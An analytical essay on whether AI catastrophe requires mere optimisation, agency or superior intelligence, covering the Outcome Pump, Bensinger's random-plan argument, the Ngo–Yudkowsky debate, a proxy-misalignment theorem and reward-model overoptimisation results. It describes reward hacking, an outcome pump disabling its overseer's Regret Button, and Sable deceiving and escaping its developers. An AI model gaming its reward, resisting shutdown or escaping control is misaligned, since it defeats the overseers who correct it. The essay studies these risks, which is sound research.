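# Hard and soft versions of AI risk: does the danger come from optimisation, agency or intelligence?

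## What is meant by hard and soft versions of AI risk

Many researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. They agree more on that conclusion than on the reasons for it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects pessimists' chains of reasoning, including one that starts from alien minds that humans cannot understand, another from robots that escape control and turn hostile, and another from networks of AIs whose goals no designer fully grasps. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical argument, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* replied that people hold the view because of many lines of evidence, which they weigh differently, rather than one crisp deduction.

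The arguments divide fairly well over whether a process with no mind would be dangerous if it found extremely good solutions to whatever problem people set it. Some pessimists say yes, because a hard enough search for the wrong thing will do the damage, whatever does the searching. Others say no, because a solution does nothing by itself and the danger comes from an agent that plans and acts to bring about a goal. Still others say no because they think the threat comes from superior intelligence, meaning something that understands the world better than people do and can outmanoeuvre them. Many writers attribute the danger to agency and superior intelligence together.

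The hard version of AI risk is the claim that strong optimisation towards a wrong target is enough to cause catastrophe, without agency or intelligence. Soft versions claim that catastrophe requires the AI system to have agency, intelligence or both. "Soft" refers to these extra requirements, not to a milder outcome, since extinction is possible on every version.

The choice between the hard and soft versions affects what would make AI safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names three "pillars of agency", each a matter of degree: goals, intelligence, and affordances, which are the means of acting on the world. The paper claims that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers it describes, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most risks of losing control. If the hard version is right, removing an AI's goals would not help much. Commercial pressure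 is a separate obstacle to removing agency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that superhuman performance may not require agency, but expects the most consequential systems to be autonomous agents because companies want less human supervision.

### Optimisation, agency and intelligence

Optimisation is any process that selects from many possibilities those that score high on some measure. The process need not think or want anything. Natural selection is the usual example. Mutations arise by chance, and organisms with useful ones leave more offspring. Over billions of years, this has produced complex animals such as rabbits. No part of the process predicts what a mutation will do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) remarks in *Optimization* that evolution is stupid by human standards, because human engineers use vastly less time and material.

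Agency is choosing actions because of their predicted effects on the world, in pursuit of a goal. An ordinary thermostat does not meet this definition, because it switches the heating on when the temperature drops below a set point and predicts nothing. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) likewise treats it as something that reacts without agency "in the stronger sense". A controller that estimates how warm the room will be in an hour with the boiler on and with it off, then picks the setting that lands nearer 20 degrees, does meet the definition, though only barely. It does very little optimisation, since it has only two options, and its knowledge is limited to one room.

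Researchers have not settled what an agent is, so it is open to dispute whether such a controller counts as one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) holds that agency comes in degrees, and says that "goal" and "belief" still need a precise definition, one that would let people measure an AI system's goals. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reviews competing definitions, including one from cybernetics that views the agent as an optimiser. Anyone who adopts that definition cannot state the hard version, since every optimiser would then be an agent.

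In most of these arguments, intelligence means skill at finding means to given ends, whatever the ends are. A pure predictor, for example, gives accurate answers about what would follow from what and does nothing else. Asked which of a thousand compounds would lower blood pressure, it names one, but it has no goal concerning anyone's blood pressure, and its answer changes nothing until someone makes the drug. The blog post *My rough categorization of AI risk types* (2023) similarly described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, as arguably a general intelligence already but apparently not dangerous, because it mostly lacked agency, goals and direct ways to interact with the world. AlphaGo was far better than any human at Go but could affect nothing outside the game. The post concludes that the danger lies in systems that are both general and agentic, which is a soft version of AI risk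 in its simplest form.

Intelligence is harder to separate from optimisation than agency is. The predictor was itself produced by training, which is an optimisation process, and skill at finding means seems to be skill at search. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". On that view, evolution optimises but is too wasteful to be intelligent, and nothing can be intelligent without optimising. The predictor supports a more modest separation, in which a system can be skilled at finding means without steering any outcome in the world.

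### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's two posts of 2008 also give a way to say how strong an optimisation process is. List every possible outcome. Rank the outcomes by the measure that the process optimises. Count those that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well, and the optimisation power is the negative logarithm of that share, to base 2:

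optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

If there are 1,024 possible wing designs, a process that delivers the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. A process that delivers the fourth best has hit a target of 4 in 1,024, which is 8 bits. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million. The heating controller has only two settings, so it can never score more than one bit. When the outcomes form a continuum and cannot be counted, a probability measure over the possibilities replaces the count.

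To call behaviour optimised, someone has to choose both a ranking and a set of possibilities, and with enough freedom in the ranking, any behaviour looks optimised. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point in the comments under *Optimization*. Yudkowsky's test is whether assuming an aim improves prediction. It is easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves, so assuming that it aims to win helps with prediction. If a coin always lands heads, assuming that it aims to do so does not improve the prediction.

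Readers commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the number ignores the resources used, so a blind search through every possibility scores as well as an elegant method that finds the same answer. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the number by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. The number also ignores the luck of being well placed, so a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account gains more optimisation power than Einstein. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star to power an endless check that the coin is gone. By the formula, it has exerted about one bit of optimisation power, because half of the outcomes would have satisfied the goal anyway.

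That example is awkward for the hard version. If a one-bit result can destroy a solar system, and a chess program can achieve many bits of optimisation within a game without affecting anyone, then bits do not measure danger. "Strong optimisation" therefore has to mean a search over possibilities that affect the outside world, scored on a measure that leaves out things people need.

### Goodhart's law, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

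Three general claims turn up again and again in these arguments, and they do not all serve the same version.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone or something optimises it hard. The measure is a proxy for what people value, and the two can agree over the ordinary range but diverge at the extremes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system trained on a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning, and the system steered the boat in circles, collecting points for as long as it could. The law does not depend on agency, and it applies equally to an exam board, a training algorithm or a breeding programme. It implies a gap between score and value but not how bad the gap will be, and in the boat's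 case the gap harmed nobody.

Orthogonality is the thesis that arbitrarily high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine decent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the thesis for instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon object that an agent with a richer kind of intelligence, which includes reflecting on its own goals, would not keep an arbitrary goal.

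Instrumental convergence is the claim that resources, survival and control help with almost any goal. For example, a system built to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing time. Critics have disputed particular subgoals. Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, and Gallow finds that some of the usual subgoals plausibly converge and others do not. Goertzel makes a more basic objection, that the subgoals only matter if they are useful for the goals real systems will have, which may be nothing like a random sample of all goals.

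Bales and colleagues point out that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume that AI systems will have goals of some kind. A soft version that involves an agent can therefore use both ideas directly. A defender of the hard version can use Goodhart's law without further argument, but has to explain separately why a search without goals would arrive at results that seize resources or disable people.

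### The labels and the people

"Hard version" and "soft version" are not established terms for this distinction, and people use them loosely. Hard and soft takeoff are established terms, but they refer to speed. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger) describes a hard takeoff as one in which a self-improving AI gains capability rapidly, over days or weeks; a soft takeoff is slower. The two distinctions are independent. A person can believe that mindless optimisation is enough for disaster and expect it to build up over decades, or fear only a superintelligent agent and expect it to arrive within a month. The paper comes close to the hard/soft distinction without using the labels. It sorts catastrophes by the power of the AI and by whose agency is at work, and includes a category for no agency at all. One example in that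 category is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which predicts something that looks good but is in fact bad.

Misuse belongs to neither version. If a terrorist asks a predictor for a pathogen, the terrorist supplies the agency, and the target is exactly what the user intended. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger lies in the raw power that artificial superintelligence would confer, and in easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. His view resembles the hard version because it requires no rogue agent, but it differs in requiring people to use that power.

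*Optimization* comes closest to an early statement of the hard version. In it, Yudkowsky writes that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Even if we call the machine mechanical and "not really intelligent", he argues, we are still dead if it outputs a sequence of actions that hacks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out intelligent life. The passage shows that the argument can drop the word "intelligence". It is less convincing as evidence that the argument can drop agency, because such a sequence of actions looks very much like the work of a planner.

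People usually link Yudkowsky with the hard version, Bostrom with superior intelligence, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with planning agents, which he calls APS systems (advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness). The links are rough, and several of these writers hold more than one version. Bales and colleagues cite Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carlsmith as sources for the argument about power-seeking agents. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes its argument as one version of the worry among others.

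### Four questions for every case

Whatever version it supports, an argument that ends in catastrophe has to answer four questions:

1. Why is the target wrong?
2. Where does the search power come from?
3. Who or what carries out the result?
4. Why does nobody stop it?

Bales and colleagues also organise their review around four questions, but they ask first why AI systems might seek power, then why they might get it, why that would be catastrophic and why people would deploy such systems. This order suits an argument about agents but leaves out the hard version, because a mindless process doesn't seek anything.

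A target can be wrong because designers chose a poor measure, as with the boat, or because training instilled something other than what they rewarded. In one experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, a system learned to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It picked up shields for protection, and kept doing so where there were no monsters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) singles out objectives that judge a system by outcomes alone. These are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but a capable enough system often exploits a loophole. The paper attributes the danger to extraordinary competence rather than incompetence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the criterion used in training, the instruction given at deployment and the objective that best describes what the system then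 does, and cautions that an argument should make clear which of these it is about.

Search power may be in the AI system, in the training that produced it, or somewhere else. Yudkowsky notes that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not one clever person. In his Outcome Pump thought experiment, a device produces whatever outcome its user specifies without anything thinking.

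The hard version is most open to objection over who or what would carry out the plan. A plan is a sequence of actions that brings about some result when someone or something performs it. Natural selection needs no separate executor because its results are living bodies, but a predictor's answer does need one. If the executor is a machine that chooses its steps to reach the goal, the argument depends on agency again. If the executors are ordinary people, the hard version needs an explanation of why they would go through with a plan that kills them.

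Soft versions can explain why nobody intervenes, because an agent that foresees interference has a reason to prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until deployment. Bales and colleagues list other reasons that depend less on a system outwitting people. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could soon be very numerous. People may hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful, and competition between companies and between governments leaves little time for caution. A defender of the hard version has to rely on reasons like these, or on people failing to see what a plan will do until it is too late.

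## Two thought experiments with no agent: the Outcome Pump and the random plan

One way to test the hard version is to imagine something that plainly has no mind but has great power over outcomes, and ask whether it would still be dangerous. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) does this with the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and flips, the device resets time whenever the coin lands tails, so the user always sees heads.

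The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general, the chance of an outcome is proportional to:

ordinary chance of the outcome × (1 − its reset probability)

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is trapped inside. The pump can't process English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, far enough from the centre to make a reset very unlikely.

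The pump also has a Regret Button, meant to protect the user from outcomes he would hate. The pump resets almost every future in which he presses the button, but futures in which he can't reach it also pass this test, and a burning beam kills him before he gets there. The pump has disabled its supervisor without foreseeing anything, whereas soft versions usually explain such behaviour by an agent that anticipates interference.

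If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes all of human morality. In a note of May 2024 he adds that the example is about how much information a target has to contain. He says it isn't about AI, and that he never meant it to show that an AI would fail to understand human values. He also mentions a real case of selection going wrong. Some biologists expected that selecting groups for small populations would favour animals that held back from breeding, but laboratory experiments produced cannibalism, especially of immature females.

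The explosion is not inevitable, though. Suppose that without the pump there is a one in ten chance that firefighters carry the mother 50 metres away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. The rescue is then 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The pump makes the explosion more likely than the rescue only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely to keep a future where she ends up 200 metres away as one where she ends up 50 metres away. If the user had asked only for her to be 50 metres away within twenty minutes, most of the futures that met the request would be ordinary rescues, so the pump would probably produce one.

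The pump is therefore dangerous when the user scores extreme outcomes far above ordinary ones, or asks for something that ordinary events almost never bring about. It produces events directly, so nobody has to carry out a plan. However, its search power comes from a time machine, which nobody has.

### A plan drawn at random

Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes an argument that needs no time machine. Bensinger worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he thinks it is a misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness. He locates the danger in any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard enough to reach. His example of such a state is one in which somebody has invented fast whole-brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain that runs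 at high speed. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Take all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, and draw one at random, with shorter plans more likely to come up.
2. Suppose that all we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve whole-brain emulation.
3. This goal is so hard that reaching it usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
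4. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes threats.
5. Human bodies, and the food, water and air that people need, are resources. People are also threats, because they could build a rival AI.
6. Pressing a button to carry out the plan would therefore very probably kill everyone.

Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not. Separately, he claims that machine learning is on course to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of John von Neumanns (the mathematician, who stands here for human brilliance). He concedes in a footnote that neither picture is a good approximation of machine learning.

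The argument applies instrumental convergence to plans instead of agents. If it works, then unlike Goodhart's law, it explains why a search without goals would arrive at results that seize resources.

The argument's steps are hard to combine. Seizing resources may raise a plan's chance of success, but the draw is already limited to plans that succeed. Extra steps also make a plan longer, and so less likely to be drawn. A defender could reply that a plan with a large surplus of resources can tolerate mistakes in its details, so more variants of it will work. They could also reply that an instruction to take everything may be shorter than an instruction to take enough while leaving what people need.

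### How much weight safe plans get

A simple calculation shows how much the second answer could matter. Measure the length of a plan in bits, and let each extra bit halve its weight in the draw:

weight of a plan = 2^(−length in bits)

Suppose a plan to take everything is L bits long, and the same plan with a clause sparing people is L + 20 bits long. The safe plan then has 2^(−20) times the weight of the lethal one, or about one millionth. If all successful plans come in pairs like this, the plan drawn is about a million times as likely to be lethal as safe.

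The result depends on the assumption that plans kill people unless they include extra instructions to spare them. But defeating eight billion people who fight back is hard, and a plan that works around them might be shorter. If lethal plans are the ones that need 20 extra bits, the same arithmetic gives them a millionth of the weight of plans that spare people. Bensinger gives reasons to think that harm is the default, but no one has measured the lengths of the plans.

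The choice of language also matters. Information theorists have shown that the lengths of a thing's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Such a program can easily be thousands of bits long, so a change of language could erase or reverse a 20-bit gap, but not a very large one. Yudkowsky's view that human values contain a great deal of information suggests a large gap, but a plan could spare people's lives without containing the whole of morality, and "without hurting anyone" is a short phrase in a language that people developed for their own use.

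Now suppose that the plans come from human engineers, and that 999 in every 1,000 of their plans spare people. Let lethal plans be k times as likely to succeed as the others. Once we learn that a plan would succeed, the chance that it is lethal is:

k ÷ (k + 999)

The chance is about 1% if k is 10, about half if k is 1,000, and 99.9% if k is a million. Drawing from human-like plans therefore helps a lot, unless the goal is so hard that peaceful plans almost never achieve it. Bensinger says we feel comfortable with everyday plans because they are weak or because human brains produced them. On his view, k should rise steeply as goals get harder.

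One reader of the post compared this reasoning to that of a hunter-gatherer who hears about airlines and microprocessors and cannot imagine how anyone would achieve such things without enslaving or killing whoever got in the way. One reply was that the comparison failed because humans have human values. That is reasonable, but accepting it means conceding the important point that a very hard goal can be achieved peacefully. The danger then depends on where the plan comes from as well as on how hard the goal is.

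### The misaimed death ray

Ruthenis (2022), in *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, similarly argues that small errors can be disastrous at high power. In the example, an engineer has to blow up Jupiter by firing a beam through a tunnel from a cavern beneath a volcano. The engineer produces the beam by striking a crystal, and the beam's direction depends on where and how hard the crystal is struck. After trials at low power, the engineer can predict the direction at the next setting with 97% confidence. At full power, the remaining error makes the beam graze the tunnel wall, and the Earth explodes.

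The obvious remedies don't help. The beam goes through shielding. An off switch is too slow, because the beam kills the engineer before he can notice the misfire. A setting low enough to be safe is too weak to destroy Jupiter. Ruthenis thinks that any sufficiently powerful AI resembles the beam, whether or not it wants anything. He also says that the analogy doesn't prove its own validity, and he wrote it for readers who already accept that premise.

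The death ray's beam is equally destructive wherever it points, but a plan gets its power from steps that fit together. An error in the design of a machine usually weakens the plan, because the machine doesn't work. The dangerous errors are in the plan's target, because the steps still fit together but lead to an outcome nobody wanted. The analogy holds only if most of the wrong targets near the right one are lethal. That is very close to the conclusion of the random-plan argument, so the death ray illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it.

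### Does training resemble a random draw?

Several commenters on Bensinger's post objected to his picture of machine learning. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. This process strongly tends to find simple networks, rather than picking evenly from all those that make few errors. A defender answered that a biased draw is still a random draw. The critics replied that this is true of any learning process, including the one that shapes a human brain, so defenders of the argument have to say what the bias is and how it differs from the human one.

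I think the critics are right about this because, as the calculation above shows, the bias alone determines whether safe plans get a millionth of the weight or nearly all of it.

A simple plan-maker can also produce complicated plans. Bensinger's draw favours plans that are short to write down, whereas training, if it favours simplicity, favours networks with simple models of the world and of how to act in it. Such a network can produce a very long plan without being more complex itself, so adding a clause that spares people need not make a plan less likely. Some readers went further and argued that a network trained on human writing will pick up much of how humans think, which would make its plans resemble human ones.

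Bensinger anticipates part of this. He says a system doesn't have to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't have to be a cloud to model clouds. He expects that most ways of imitating people extremely well involve a complex and alien optimisation process. He also says it isn't obvious to him that systems like GPT could scale up to inventing whole-brain emulation. His reply is a reason not to assume that a good imitator shares human values, but it doesn't show that the imitator's plans would resemble a length-weighted draw.

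### What conditioning on success brings in

The phrase "all we know is that the plan would succeed" also leaves out how much work it takes to find such a plan. If a working plan depends on getting 1,000 yes-or-no choices right, a random draw would find it about once in 2^1000 attempts, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to find out which plans work. A time machine could do that, but without one the task requires a system that can predict what would happen if people or machines carried out each plan. For a technology that nobody has invented, such predictions require a superhuman understanding of the world, which is a form of instrumental intelligence.

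A defender can reply that the argument is about the plan, not whatever produced it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, debated this with him in writing in September 2021, and Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. In his notes, Soares summed up the view by saying that the consequentialism (selecting actions for their results) is "in the plan, not the cognition". He imagines a plan for making its user rich and famous by founding a company. If the plan works almost every time, whatever rivals do, it must include ways of spotting obstacles and getting round them, and it would be alarming wherever it came from.

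Soares compares such a plan to a laser because its steps reinforce one another, whereas the steps of a clumsy plan work against each other and achieve little. To reach a distant target despite interference, a plan needs some way to adjust along the way. People who try to shut it down are another source of interference, so the same features that make the plan effective would also make it hard to stop. The theorems behind this view do not specify what the plan's target is.

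This explains well why nobody would intervene, but it reintroduces an agent. Something that observes the results so far, predicts what would happen next and picks its next step accordingly meets the definition of an agent. The plan might be a set of instructions for a person or a computer, but once either follows them, there is an agent. Soares accepts something close to this, since what he calls a plan includes an AI that revises its plans as it goes, whether alone or together with humans.

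The preference for short plans makes this more likely. A fixed list of movements would need an entry for every situation that might come up, as well as the results of experiments that nobody has run. Instructions for building a program that runs the experiments and responds to the results would be far shorter, so Bensinger's random draw would probably pick a plan of that kind. His argument doesn't need an agent to write the plan, but it is much harder to make without an agent that carries it out.

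The thought experiments still support a narrower claim, which is that a plan powerful enough to achieve something superhumanly hard isn't safe merely because the system that wrote it has no goals.

### Ngo's objections

Ngo's main doubt was whether ability and agency necessarily develop together. He thought AIs might become much better than people at understanding the world while being much less agentic. His evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but became incoherent when it ran for long. He also argued that evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, whereas nobody trains a network on mathematics to do those things.

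Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and that deeper problem-solving would carry over from one task to another. A system trained to drive red cars, for example, would be able, or very nearly able, to drive blue ones. He granted that a superhuman theorem prover without agency might be much easier to build than a superhuman agent, but he knew of no way to save the world with proofs alone. He wanted an AI that could perform what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

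Here Yudkowsky accepts that a very strong search can be fairly safe if it is confined to mathematics. His pessimism comes partly from his belief that only dangerous work would be useful enough. Someone who thinks that governments could slow AI development, or that modest systems could help make later ones safe, can agree with much of what he says about search and still be more hopeful.

Ngo then asked about a planner that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose them. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines (molecular-scale machines), he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo also suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky thought this idea was coherent and somewhat less dangerous, but said anyone could describe the real world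 to the planner and call it a hypothesis. Soares pointed out that the planner would still only describe actions, whereas an agent would take them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said one line of code was enough to remove that difference.

Somebody still has to write the one line of code that turns the planner into an agent. This shows that a planner without goals is easy to convert, but not that it is dangerous as it stands. Yudkowsky's other point supports the hard version better. A plan that would kill its operators in the hypothetical case might also kill them in the real one, and they might carry it out without realising the danger.

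Yudkowsky also proposed judging how dangerous a plan is by how much work went into finding it. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" has output a plan of sorts, but it did no work to find it, so it poses no threat. Ngo wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system capable of designing nanomachines. He added that the distinction between solving the problem and manipulating people might exist only in Ngo's description. For a time machine that maximises paperclips, making paperclips and deceiving bystanders are both outputs that lead to more paperclips.

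Ngo's broadest objection was that Yudkowsky trusted a single abstraction, consequentialism, too much. Humans pursue goals in very different ways depending on the culture they grow up in, and Ngo expected the first AIs above human level to depart from the ideal in their own ways. Yudkowsky replied that such departures already begin to fade in people like von Neumann, and that a pivotal act would take abilities well beyond the human level. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in his early writing on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, and they opened their next dialogue with that charge. Yudkowsky had already conceded that AI capabilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, which had surprised him. He suggested that Ngo's complaint about consequentialism might be what failing to grasp an abstraction feels like. That may be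 true, but someone who understood the abstraction and the abstraction was mistaken would have the same complaint, so the reply doesn't help anyone decide which is the case.

### Does Yudkowsky hold the hard version?

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks to Ngo state the hard version almost exactly. He says that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, and that the danger doesn't come from the details of how the planning works. He recalls that the idea became clear to him while he was writing an unpublished story about time travel. In the story, the people who built the time machine die because events have to be consistent and they would otherwise have prevented the journey. He later told people to picture a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine with no mind. He says that building deadly nanomachines would lead to more paperclips, and that this is a fact about the world and not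 about the maximiser.

Yudkowsky's forecasts about real AI depend instead on what kind of system training is likely to produce, and on deep problem-solving patterns that carry over between tasks. Rohin Shah (2022), who summarised the debate in his *Alignment Newsletter*, likewise describes Yudkowsky's claim as being about the simplest way to get plans that change the world, and therefore about what people will build first. That claim could be false even if every powerful plan were dangerous.

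Some readers think that Yudkowsky simply means coherent optimisation when he talks about agency. There is some support for this in the dialogues. He describes a cat as a "baby consequentialist", although he thinks much of the selection behind its mouse-catching took place during evolution and earlier learning, and not in its brain at the time. He also says that asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for water that isn't wet. On so broad a definition the Outcome Pump is an agent too, and Yudkowsky can't be defending a danger without agents. If agency requires prediction, the pump is not an agent. Much of the disagreement about whether he holds the hard version comes down to this choice of definition. (Carlsmith's argument about planning agents is a better place to judge the theorems on coherent choice that Yudkowsky cites.)

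Bensinger's post has a similar mixture. He says the danger is inherent in plans, but his tweet-length summary of his main concern is about AIs with vastly superhuman scientific ability that pursue unintended goals and try to control all resources. That is a soft version involving both intelligence and agency.

The same is true of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book for a general audience. Its central claim is about superintelligence, which they describe in terms of predicting and steering the world. They argue that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will also teach it to behave as though it wants things. By wanting they mean moving steadily towards an outcome, and they make no claim about feelings. In the book's main scenario, an AI named Sable hides what it is doing, escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. Sable plans,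 deceives and understands the world better than its opponents do. Their notion of agency is thin, but the catastrophe they warn about still depends on an agent with superior intelligence.

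## Optimising an incomplete measure: a theorem and an experiment

The hard version would be better supported if somebody could prove or measure the damage that mindless optimisation does. A starting point is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when a system optimises a function of many variables, but its objective depends on only some of them, it often sets the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may badly dislike the result. For example, a program that designs a bus timetable purely to shorten journeys will cut every stop it is free to cut.

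Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this observation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A designer gives a "robot" a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world little by little, within the resource limits, until the proxy is as high as possible.

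### Ten units of resource

Suppose there are ten units to divide between a, which the proxy measures, and b, which it leaves out. The true value to people is:

true value = √a + √b

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either thing adds less than the one before.

| a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Raising *a* from 2 to 5 helps people, because they were short of it, but raising it to 10 leaves them worse off than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy could not tell when to stop.

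Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, as b does here. They also prove that true value can fall below any given level, but only under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad (formally, the set of feasible states above any given value is compact). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its lowest level. If the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy can increase to its limit while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

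The ten-unit example does not meet the condition about the floor. Nobody can have less than zero of b, and the square root of zero is zero, so the worst outcome is 3.16, about a quarter below the starting value. Now replace the square roots with logarithms:

true value = ln a + ln b

The value is 2.77 at (2, 8) and 3.22 at (5, 5), but −2.30 at (9.99, 0.01), and it falls without limit as b approaches zero. The search is the same in both cases. Square roots might suit parking spaces, which people can do without, and logarithms might suit breathable air. By the theorem, a search will use up whatever the measure omits, but whether that is a nuisance or a disaster depends on what was left out.

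A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), made much the same point, writing in summary that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review listed a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box, so their theorem holds whatever algorithm it uses. This fits the hard version, because the theorem applies equally to a blind allocation rule and a scheming machine. But the model assumes that the robot can alter every attribute of the world directly and that the proxy never changes. It therefore doesn't explain who would carry out the result or why nobody would stop it.

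The theorem no longer guarantees a loss once people can change the proxy. At (2, 8), an extra unit of a is worth twice as much as an extra unit of b, so a is the right thing to measure. At (5, 5) they are worth the same, and a designer who kept checking would stop there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly updating the proxy this way makes people steadily better off if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot may waste resources, the only choice with a guaranteed result is to switch it off at once.

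They add that the robot must not hinder people from adjusting the proxy. Even a process without foresight could hinder them, as the Outcome Pump did when it kept its user from pressing the Regret Button.

### Overoptimising a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores any answer. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer. Measuring how badly this proxy fails requires many human judgements, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people.

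This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of GPT-3 models against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

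The experiment used two methods of optimisation. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it becomes more likely to give answers that the proxy scores highly. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged model writes n answers to the same question, the proxy scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

To measure how far either method had moved the answers from where they began, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the optimised system gives the same answers with the same probabilities as the original, and it grows as they differ. The fitted curves use its square root, d:

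gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score began to fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested whether it predicted new results for n up to 60,000.

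The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the answer is no better than one chosen without any optimisation. The second distance is twice the first, so the divergence is four times as large.

Proxies improved when trained on more comparisons judged by the gold model, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters didn't make the overoptimisation worse, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence, like optimisation power in bits, is a poor way to compare different methods.

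Gao and colleagues think the fall came mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the proxy might keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helped. The researchers thought the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimisation can defeat its own purpose even when the model isn't scheming.

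The experiment is much weaker evidence of danger. The gold model was itself only a stand-in for human judgement, so it leaves out any gap between what people approve of and what they want. The harm consisted of worse answers to written questions.

### Selection without an agent

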